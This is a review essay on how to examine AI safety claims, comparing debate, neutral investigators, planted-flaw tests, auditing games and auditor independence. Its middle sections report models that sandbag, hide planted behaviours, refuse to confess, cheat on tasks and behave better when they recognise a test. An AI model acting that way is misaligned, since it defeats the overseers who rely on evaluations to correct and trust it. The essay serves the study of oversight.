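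The Google DeepMind team found the opposite in preliminary tests, where a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. The results may differ because training gives a solver thousands of chances to learn what a fixed critic overlooks, whereas Arcadia Alignment picked the best of up to twenty samples, on 28 questions. A competent critic may therefore be enough for a one-off review, but over a series of reviews the critic needs to keep changing the questions.

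In Arcadia Alignment's tests, letting the solver reply to the critic improved accuracy on code and logic puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs. Together with the other results, this suggests that replies are most useful when the judge is weak or the critic has learned to bluff.

### Consultants, critics and neutral investigators

None of these experiments compares an opposing debater with a neutral investigator. In consultancy, a single advocate defends one answer and chooses what to show the judge. When debate beats consultancy, the result supports adding a critic to an unchallenged safety case, but it doesn't support choosing that critic over an official who searches for evidence on both sides.

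The free critic in Elasky and colleagues' study had no side to defend, so it was closer to a neutral examiner than to an opponent. The commenter who questioned the study's statistics also made this point, calling the procedure a "scaffolded grader", and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial. The study is one of the clearest recent successes for "debate", but it is better evidence for independent examination than for partisan attack. However, the critic could examine only what the proposer had written and had no records to search.

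Google DeepMind also trained a critic with a neutral incentive, rewarding it whenever the judge reached the true verdict, but it improved only slowly. When the same model was rewarded for reaching the true verdict itself, with no judge to persuade, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. The two scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that an examiner may know the answer and still fail to convince the judge. Outside the laboratory, nobody could reward a reviewer this way, because the purpose of the review is to find the true verdict.

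Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, built a system closer to a mixed court. Two models separately quoted evidence for and against a factual claim. A third, the auditor, read each quotation without being told which side it was meant to support. A fixed rule then used the remaining findings to reach a verdict or return none.

On 300 claims, this tribunal was right on 153 to 164, fewer than a single small model's 186, largely because it reached no verdict on almost half of them. Using the tribunal's verdict where it reached one and the small model's elsewhere raised the total to 195, but a majority vote over five answers from the small model gave 196 at a similar cost. This shows why a study should compare any elaborate procedure with a simple one that costs the same. The outcome depended heavily on which model served as auditor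 and hardly at all on which models gathered the quotations, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that the quality of the checking matters most.

Every model worked from the same prepared evidence, so the auditor had no independent access to evidence. In an earlier version, the tribunal could search archived web pages. In each of two sets of a hundred claims, it got three fewer right than a single judge did, while using twelve to thirteen times as many model calls. Because that trial combined searching for evidence with judging it, it cannot show which step was at fault.

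Recchia and colleagues instead studied judges who could investigate for themselves. In their second study, people researched a model's long answers online, and some also received the model's advice on how to check them. The advice gave no overall advantage. Both groups grew more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The freedom to search does not help much if investigators start by expecting the claim to be true. Leveson warned of this confirmation bias in people who write safety cases.

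*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how well AI judges could tell whether a source supported a claim. Without the source, judges of differing ability all scored between 0.57 and 0.59 on a scale where guessing earns 0.5. With it, they scored between 0.78 and 0.80. Greater ability did not make up for the missing source. Even an expert examiner would probably have the same difficulty checking a developer's safety claims without its test logs.

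The hidden-text design could supply the missing comparison with little extra work. One neutral model would read the whole story, answer the judge's questions and report the evidence on both sides. Two opposed debaters would get the same story and the same word limit. A further version could hide part of the story from one debater, to mimic an outside critic who cannot see a developer's records. None of the 2025 or 2026 studies discussed above ran either test.

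## Tests with planted flaws in papers and AI models

Judges in debate experiments choose between answers they are given. A reviewer of a safety case has a harder job, because nobody tells them whether there is a flaw or where it is. Researchers measure how well reviewers find flaws with planted-flaw tests, in which they hide a known flaw in a document or an AI model and count how many reviewers find it.

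### What a planted flaw can measure

Experimenters who plant flaws know how many there are, which nobody knows for a real safety case, so they can work out what share a reviewer found. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which inserts contradictions into research papers, points out that experimenters can also control the type and severity of each error, and that an AI reviewer cannot look up the answer online. In one example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the experimenters changed a 2.25-fold speed-up near the start of a paper to 2.5 and left the correct figure in the results. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) inserted only errors that undermine a paper's key claims, which are closer to a defeater that breaks a safety case.

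Tests with planted flaws cover only flaws that the experimenter thought of. An experimenter could delete a known hazard from a safety case and see who notices, but could not do this with a hazard nobody has thought of. Counting detected flaws also doesn't measure false alarms, so the experimenter must give reviewers a copy without planted flaws as well. Someone must then decide which objections to that copy are wrong, since a real paper usually has some errors of its own.

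### Journal reviewers

In 2008, Schroter and others tested reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. They took three papers on randomised trials, inserted nine major and five minor errors, and sent them out for review. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29% to 33%.

Individual reviewers differed by more than luck would explain. For the lowest of those averages, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors, but it would have been about 1.4 at most if the reviewers had been equally good. Some reviewers were evidently better than others or tried harder, so the choice of reviewer matters.

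Reviewers do not seem to do better with real errors than with planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

Attempts to improve reviewers have had little success. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, covering 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of their reports. Results differed between the trials, so a modest benefit remains possible. Hiding the authors' names improved reviews in one randomised trial but not in two larger ones, according to *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review*.

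The results for signed reviews conflict too. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* describes a *BMJ* trial that found no significant difference in quality and a study at a psychiatry journal in which signed reports were 5.5% better. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* mentions a study in which reviewers who signed recommended publication more often, so they may also be more lenient. Most of this research rates the report as a whole, and a polite, well-organised report can still miss the main error.

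A journal reviewer is usually neutral, like an inquisitorial investigator, but cannot question the laboratory's staff or demand its records. Reviewers also spend little time on each manuscript, a little under two hours in one *BMJ* trial. The detection rate of about 30% is therefore a reasonable first guess for a neutral expert who reads only a published risk report. An investigator with a right to the developer's records might do much better, but these experiments cannot show by how much.

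### AI reviewers

Early AI reviewers did badly on this kind of test. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) edited nearly 150 papers on AI and language processing so that the conclusions no longer followed from the evidence. Some edits presented a correlation as a cause, and others removed the conditions under which a finding held. The edits had no significant effect on the AI reviews.

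*ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 of these altered papers to compare several AI reviewers. The best found 27% of the errors and the next best 21%. In some of the failures, the reviewer had recorded the error in its working log but left it out of the final review. A safety board that sees only the final review would miss such errors, which is a reason to ask for the working notes as well. In *BadScientist* (2025), AI reviewers of fabricated papers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still recommended accepting it.

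Newer models do much better, at least on errors a reader can locate in a specific line. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, 15 on astrophysics and 15 on machine learning. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency and ranged from subtle to blatant. Eleven AI reviewers read three altered copies and one clean copy of each paper, and a twelfth did so only for the astrophysics papers. Overall detection rates ranged from 1% for a small model trained on past reviews to 81% for GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions.

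### Attack or assess

None of these studies told some reviewers to attack a paper and others to assess it. The closest comparison is between the different instructions that Zubeldia and colleagues tried. One was a plain request for a referee report, and another was a short list of faults to look for, such as unsupported citations and inconsistent numbers. The longest, at nearly 6,000 words, also explained how to check for each fault. The table gives the results for astrophysics. "False" is the share of a reviewer's objections to clean papers that a panel judged clearly wrong.

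| Reviewer | Found, plain request | Found, list of faults | Found, full instructions | False, plain request | False, list of faults | False, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 68.9% | 61.3% | 8.7% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 20.9% | 37.3% | 7.0% | 27.3% | 5.6% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8% | 53.1% | 61.0% | 7.4% | 16.7% | 3.5% |

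With the short list of faults, every reviewer found more errors, but a larger share of their objections were false, mostly about mathematics. The full instructions reduced the false objections again, though not reliably on the machine-learning papers, and only GPT-5.5 then found substantially fewer errors. A red-teamer told only to look for problems may behave like the models given the short list, so it is probably worth specifying how to verify a suspicion before reporting it.

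*BadScientist* found a sharper tradeoff with OpenAI's older model o3. A version that only looked for fabrication caught 98% of fabricated papers but also flagged 84% of the others. A version that combined detection with an ordinary review caught 82% and wrongly flagged 45%, which made it more accurate overall (67% against 57%). Two other models did little better than guessing in either version, and sometimes did worse.

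Zubeldia and colleagues also found that a reviewer might not use the access it has. Claude Code could download the papers that a manuscript cited, but it never did so for astrophysics manuscripts when given full instructions. Their own system, Skepthical, had to open the cited paper for every claim it selected for checking. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, where the models had apparently already learned the literature. Most of the citation errors that Skepthical missed were in claims it had not selected. A regulator with a legal right to a developer's test logs could likewise fail to open them, or open the wrong ones.

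### Five reviewers and their shared blind spots

Using several reviewers can catch flaws that one would miss, but it also raises more false alarms. Suppose five reviewers work independently and each has a 25% chance of finding any given flaw, slightly below the rate for the *BMJ* reviewers. The chance that at least one of them finds it is about 76% (1 − 0.75⁵). If each reviewer also has a 10% chance of objecting to a sound document, the chance that at least one of them does so is 41%.

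The 76% figure assumes that a flaw missed by one reviewer is no more likely to be missed by the next. This is rarely true, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. In an extreme case, no reviewer can find half of the flaws, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each of the others. Each reviewer still finds one flaw in four on average, but five reviewers together find only 48%, and adding more reviewers can never raise the total above 50%.

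Zubeldia and colleagues measured how much AI reviewers overlap in the errors they catch. On the astrophysics papers, the correlation between pairs of reviewers ranged from about 0.2 to 0.54, where 0 means that they overlap only by chance and 1 means that they catch exactly the same errors. To apply this to the five reviewers, assume that the difficulty of flaws follows a beta distribution, a standard way to model probabilities that vary from case to case. With a correlation of 0.2, the chance that all five miss a flaw is

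3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 = 3/8

The first reviewer misses the flaw 75% of the time. A miss suggests that the flaw is hard to find, so the second reviewer's chance of missing it is 80%, and the chance keeps rising with each further miss. The group finds the flaw 62.5% of the time, instead of the 76% expected if the reviewers' misses were independent. With a correlation of 0.54, it finds the flaw about 45% of the time, which is less than twice the rate for one reviewer. These estimates are rough because most of the AI reviewers individually did better than finding one flaw in four.

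Reviewers who use different methods overlap less in the errors they find. Skepthical found the most citation errors in astrophysics, and Claude Code with full instructions found the most numerical ones, often by writing short programs to check them. For both types of error, the correlation between the two systems was about 0.04. A second reviewer who repeats the first one's method is likely to add much less than one who uses a different method.

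People who test AI models also tend to try the same things. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people looked for failures in a generative AI system. Without AI help, only two tried to extract private information. A random team of five from this group would include at least one of those two about 14% of the time. An AI assistant more than tripled the share of attempts that succeeded, but the average number of failure types each person covered rose only from 2.4 to 2.6, which was not a significant change. Assigning each reviewer a different type of failure to look for might therefore widen coverage more than making everyone more productive.

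### Teams that search for a hidden flaw

Unlike a paper, which stays the same while someone reads it, an AI model can behave well during an examination and badly afterwards. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is.

In 2025, Marks and others ran a game in which teams investigated a model with a hidden aim of reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in how its training scored it. The model also had extra training to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

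That game had no harmless models, so it didn't test whether a team would wrongly suspect one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some. Its red team made five models. Three performed normally and two sandbagged, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could. A secret password restored a sandbagging model's full performance, which let the red team check that the model still had the ability. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

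The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and accusing all three normal models. In a further 80 person-hours, they could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Declaring every model normal without testing would have got three right. The game had too few models and only one team of investigators, so it cannot give a reliable detection rate, but it shows how badly a serious investigation can go when someone has prepared the evidence to mislead the investigators.

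Training a model on a single correct answer to a question from the test did restore the full performance of every sandbagger. The same training sometimes improved normal models as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. A developer who wants to show that a model is incapable of a dangerous task does not need that proof, because it can train the model this way before testing it. The method failed when the training examples came from a different test, and Taylor and colleagues warn that it may work less well on models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own.

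The investigators in this game were closer to inquisitorial examiners than to opponents, because they had to clear normal models as well as identify bad ones, and they reported their evidence to a referee. The team that made the models was the adversary, playing the part of a dishonest developer or a deceptive model. Neither game compared these investigators with critics who gained only from finding fault.

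### Automated auditors

Human teams are expensive and can search each model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat the search many times. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered users, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. They also trained all the versions not to confess. The auditor investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

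The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool used a second AI model to write many different openings for a text, which the model under investigation then continued without the usual chat format. The continuations sometimes contained material that the model had not produced in conversation. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. Averaged across all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest type of model and 22.2% of the hardest.

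Repeating the same search would not have closed the gap, because the auditor kept finding the same behaviours. Using conversation alone, it found a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 investigations but its habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When the auditor could also read transcripts from Petri, a tool that automatically tests models in many invented scenarios, its attention shifted, and it found deference in 41 investigations but the concern for animals in only 37.

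Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity helped the auditor on the easier models, but on average made it slightly worse on the harder ones. One tool pushed models towards honesty and led them to confess to faults they did not have. The auditor followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, the auditor saw the right evidence but did not understand it. For example, a tool showed that a model was responding to the format of programming tests, but the auditor did not work out that the model was cheating on them.

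These figures are probably low for current auditors, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. But the test was also easier than a real audit, because every model had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses carried no penalty. A developer's board that received ten accusations, most of them false, would have to work out which one to believe.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods become less reliable if a model detects that it is being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI counts test awareness as an important limitation of its own evaluations, because models that recognise a test may change their behaviour. *Like US models, Chinese AI is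 learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within months.

Recognising a test matters mainly if it changes how a model behaves. Anthropic looked for such changes by examining its models' internal activity during safety audits. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

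A small experiment suggests the change can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task.

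If those rates held generally, a reviewer who ran the task ten times would have a 98% chance of seeing the model cheat at least once without the line, and a 52% chance with it. Extra reviewers who used the same recognisable test would have the same problem, whether their job was to attack the safety claim or to weigh it. They would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from real work, or records of how it behaves in ordinary use, most of which the developer holds.

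## Field studies of who appoints and pays the examiner

A reviewer who finds a flaw must also be willing to report it. A reviewer in a planted-flaw test risks nothing by doing so, because the experimenters want to hear about the flaw, but one hired by a developer might lose the next contract. This dependence on the client is separate from the reviewer's role. Two experiments, one with pollution auditors in India and one with forensic psychologists in the United States, changed the examiner's relationship with the client while keeping the examiner's role the same.

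### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors need technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off any auditor who files a false report.

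Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this system produced largely fictional readings. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. When independent engineering colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% of their readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. The auditors put 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the independent readings fell in that range.

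Duflo and colleagues then worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants over two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. The engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

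The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit near the end of the experiment, pooled across all pollutants and calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| System | According to auditors | According to back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at reformed plants, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

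About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed audit system than at the others. Most of the difference was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator responded to violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of its responses to readings slightly above it. An honest review of an AI developer would probably also change the developer's behaviour only if somebody acts on the findings.

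### Which part of the reform worked

Every treated plant received all the reforms together, so the experiment cannot show what random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each reform separately, and they doubted that some would work without the others. For example, a plant could bribe an assigned auditor whose work nobody checked. An auditor who faced occasional checks but still relied on plants for business would profit from a reputation for leniency.

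The evidence about individual parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants was falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, with no such jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms also reported more accurately at ordinary plants soon after a back-check on one of their clients among those plants, which suggests that the risk of being caught mattered too.

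*Outsider Oversight* (2022) applies the trial to AI. It describes the trial as showing that audits were more accurate when auditors were paid from a common pool, and concludes that companies should ideally neither select nor pay their own auditors. That advice is reasonable, but a policymaker who adopted only the common pool would leave out the back-checks and the bonus, for which the trial offers at least some separate evidence. Credit ratings provide a more direct clue about the effect of payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

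Client-paid auditing is still the norm. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, large online platforms appoint their own auditors and must consider specific independence criteria when choosing them. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the audited company is responsible for making sure that the auditor meets these criteria.

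### Experts who know who hired them

The Gujarat auditors had a financial reason to misreport, but experts' judgements can also shift without any reward for a particular answer. Field studies had found that forensic experts tended to favour the side that hired them, but lawyers might have chosen experts who already agreed with them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues separated the effect of working for a side from the effect of lawyers' choices by assigning experts to sides at random.

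Researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from case files. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how they led the experts to think they were working for one side in a real case. The experts first attended free training on two standard risk-assessment tools. About three weeks later, each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. All the experts then scored the same files for the same fee, and only four guessed that the case was not real.

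The shift in an expert's judgement towards the side that hired them is called the allegiance effect. Its size depended on the tool:

- The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) has a maximum score of 40 and requires a clinician to judge traits such as lack of remorse. Prosecution experts scored the three main cases about three points higher on average than defence experts. If one expert from each side scored the same offender, the prosecution's expert was more than six points higher in 29% of pairings. Ordinary measurement error would produce such a gap in under 3%.
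- The Static-99R estimates the risk of reoffending from more standardised items, and the effect on it was smaller. The prosecution's expert was more than two standard errors higher (twice the usual measurement error) in 18% to 20% of pairings.

The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert would about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if allegiance had no influence.

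Allegiance can still affect how evaluators interpret a score, even when a fixed scoring method seems to leave less room for it. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 evaluators, in which those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to prefer ways of reporting scores that made the risk look as low as possible. The same could happen with an automated test of an AI model. Two reviewers might agree that the model failed 12% of the tasks but disagree, in line with their clients' interests, about whether it is safe.

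Experts were also poor judges of their own bias. When Murrie and Boccaccini later asked participants who was most vulnerable to it, they tended to name people unlike themselves. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. In the experiment, experience did not change the effect. A reviewer's sincere assurance that a client does not influence their judgement is therefore weak evidence.

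### Whether opposite biases cancel out

Two biased experts can give a judge an unbiased average if they lean equally far in opposite directions. Suppose a neutral expert would give an offender 29 points on the PCL-R, just below the score of 30 usually taken to indicate danger, and each side's expert leans by 1.5 points. The prosecution's expert gives 30.5, the defence's gives 27.5, and the average is still 29. Murrie and colleagues' experiment cannot confirm that real biases are this symmetrical, because every expert in it worked for one side or the other.

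The judge must also trust both experts equally. Pacific Standard mentions other work by Murrie and Boccaccini suggesting that jurors in sexual predator cases doubt the defence's experts more than the state's. A juror who gave the state's expert twice the weight would reach a score of 29.5 instead of 29, and one who ignored the defence's expert would put the offender above the danger mark.

Even when the average is right, a judge who hears one expert say 24 and another say 34 cannot tell whether the case is ambiguous or the experts are partisan. Averaging also doesn't help when one reviewer says a safety test was too easy and another says it was adequate, because the judge then has to examine the test. Most reviews of AI developers have no second expert to offset the first one's bias.

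### Court-appointed experts

A court can appoint its own experts instead of relying on those hired by the parties. In 1988, researchers at the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, asked every active federal trial judge about this practice. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) reports that 86 of the 431 judges who replied had ever appointed one, and just over half of those had done so only once. Yet 87% of those who answered the question thought such experts could help in at least some cases.

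When judges appointed a doctor in a medical malpractice case, it was usually because the parties' experts flatly contradicted each other, which suggests that opposed experts leave some judges confused. In patent cases, the appointed engineer more often explained the technology. Judges said they did not appoint experts more often because they respected the adversarial process, recognised the need too late, or had no way to pay the expert, especially when one party was poor.

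The judges reported that an appointed expert's evidence strongly influenced the outcome. That influence is useful if the expert is right, but the survey did not measure whether these cases ended in better decisions.

A recent German experiment gives a rough idea of how appointment affects judgement. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students the same ambiguous file on alleged child abuse and asked how credible the accusation was. Participants learned from a letter and the record of a phone call that they were working for the defence, for the alleged victim's lawyer or for the court. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, but the defence's experts chose more evidence against the accusation than the alleged victim's experts did, a difference of 0.19 on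 a scale from −1 to 1. The court's experts fell in between and did not differ significantly from either side.

This is only weak evidence for appointment, and it doesn't separate the effect of who the client was from the effect of what the client's letter said. Each side's letter argued its own position, while the court's letter set out both. Experts who received the court's letter found the case harder than the defence's experts did. A balanced briefing may help reviewers notice that a case is uncertain, whoever pays them.

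Structured reasoning did not remove the bias. Half of Otzipka and Volbert's participants had to list the evidence and compare it with three competing explanations, but this did not significantly change their ratings or their choice of evidence. In earlier experiments the paper describes, asking experts to consider evidence on both sides did not help either. A checklist in a safety review might improve its coverage, but these results give little reason to expect it to offset the reviewer's dependence on the developer.

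### Blinded experts

Blinding is a more direct remedy. An intermediary chooses the expert and passes on the file without saying which side wants the opinion, so the expert has no side to favour. The case for blinding follows from Murrie and colleagues' experiment, in which the groups differed only in the supposed client and a short talk. However, the experiment had no blinded group, so it does not show how accurate blinded experts would be.

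Blinding does not remove opinions that experts already hold. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Of these, 68% would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 20% refused all such work. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and this group opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 68% did. The experts available to a court may therefore hold different views from the profession as a whole. AI reviewers could sort themselves similarly if people who strongly distrust a developer refuse to sign its confidentiality agreements.

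A client can also defeat blinding by commissioning five blinded reports and submitting the most favourable one, so the intermediary should disclose every report. Hiding the developer's name from an AI reviewer would often be impractical, because the documents and the model would reveal it. Parts of the work are easier to blind. For example, one team could collect transcripts from several companies' models, remove the names and ask a second team to judge which transcripts show dangerous behaviour.

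### Opposing experts questioned together

Some courts question the opposing experts at the same time, a practice known as concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". The judge works through an agenda of disputed topics and asks each expert the same questions, and the experts can comment on one another's answers. The parties' lawyers may then ask their own questions. English courts adopted formal rules for the practice in 2013, after a pilot that began in Manchester in 2010.

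The Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016) quotes a family court judge who heard three experts concurrently in four hours, when he might have expected their evidence to take two days. He also thought the method kept attention on the main issues and discouraged point-scoring. The council surveyed judges, lawyers and expert witnesses about whether the method was meeting its aims, but their opinions cannot show whether the courts' decisions were correct. In the United States, the Civil Jury Project (2016) found no empirical studies of the method.

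In a later experiment, Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) tested whether testifying together makes experts less partisan. They asked clinicians and advanced students to judge whether a defendant was criminally responsible. Some testified in the usual adversarial way, some wrote a joint report and testified together, and others worked for the court. Experts who testified together were just as partisan as those who testified separately. Prosecution and defence experts differed by 1.87 standard deviations, and the gap did not shrink as the case went on.

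That gap is much larger than the one Murrie and colleagues found, probably in part because Perillo and colleagues grouped the experts by their existing attitudes instead of assigning sides at random. Only 48 of the 93 participants stayed until the testimony stage, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from joint questioning. Joint questioning may help the judge even if neither expert changes their mind, since each can point out what the other's answer leaves out. For a safety claim, it would also force the developer's reviewer and an outside critic to answer the same question about the same test.

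### The case against appointed neutrals

Examiners' independence from the developer is useful only if the body that appoints them wants to hear bad news. A captured regulator, meaning one that has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control, could appoint lenient examiners and pay them from public funds, and they would still look independent. The Gujarat experiment did not test for this, because the researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might fade over time if, for example, the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

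A regulator can be captured without corruption, because it may need the industry's technical knowledge and its staff may hope to work in the industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, public registers of conflicts of interest, and limits on selling other services to an audited company. It would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. The same rules would make sense for the officials who choose the auditors.

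Neutral experts may also share assumptions that none of them thinks to question. Cecil and Willging found that judges had little difficulty finding experts because the judges used their own personal and professional contacts, and that the parties usually took no part in nominating them. In AI, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that companies may draw auditors from a narrow group. Appointing more auditors would add little if they shared the same assumptions. A panel drawn from several disciplines, like the one a US court appointed in the breast implant litigation, reduces this risk. Letting the developer's critics nominate some members might reduce it further.

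The hardest problem is motivating a neutral examiner to keep looking, because an examiner on a flat fee earns the same whether they stop at the first reassuring result or continue. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, such an examiner searches too little, and in the laboratory, partisans with a weak case bought more facts than neutral attorneys. The reform in Gujarat avoided this problem because the auditors had a fixed list of things to measure. An auditor could earn the full accuracy bonus, which covered six measures of water pollution and three of air pollution, without looking for an illegal pipe behind the factory.

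Independent appointment is therefore best suited to tests that are already specified, such as rerunning a developer's evaluations and reporting the results honestly. To find dangers those tests don't cover, a regulator could also reward examiners for documenting flaws or fund a critic to look for them.

### Evaluators who depend on access

Some AI evaluators refuse payment from developers to stay independent. They may still need the developer's permission, as METR does, to test an unreleased model or read internal records. A developer that dislikes a critical report can invite someone else next time, as a plant in Gujarat could hire a different auditor. An evaluator that loses access may also lose its influence, and perhaps the donors who fund it because of that access.

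None of these studies measured the effect of access separately from that of money, so its size is unknown. But Otzipka and Volbert list three ways allegiance can arise: through financial dependence, a feeling of belonging to the client's team, and a tendency to focus on evidence that fits the client's position. An unpaid evaluator who spends weeks working with a developer's staff, and hears the developer's account of the risks first, is still exposed to the last two. Murrie and colleagues' experiment found allegiance after a 15-minute talk.

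Rules about money would miss much of a developer's influence over its evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. A useful disclosure would also cover who chose the evaluator, who can withdraw access, whether the developer may edit the report, and what happened after earlier critical findings.

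The closest equivalent to the Gujarat reform would be to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* proposes giving early access to a group of outside auditors whom the developer did not select. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts that private auditors appointed by a public body will have fewer conflicts of interest, but warns that they may cause delays and get less access than the public body itself. A developer that cannot choose its examiner may also be less willing to cooperate, so public appointment works best if the developer is required to open its records to the appointee.

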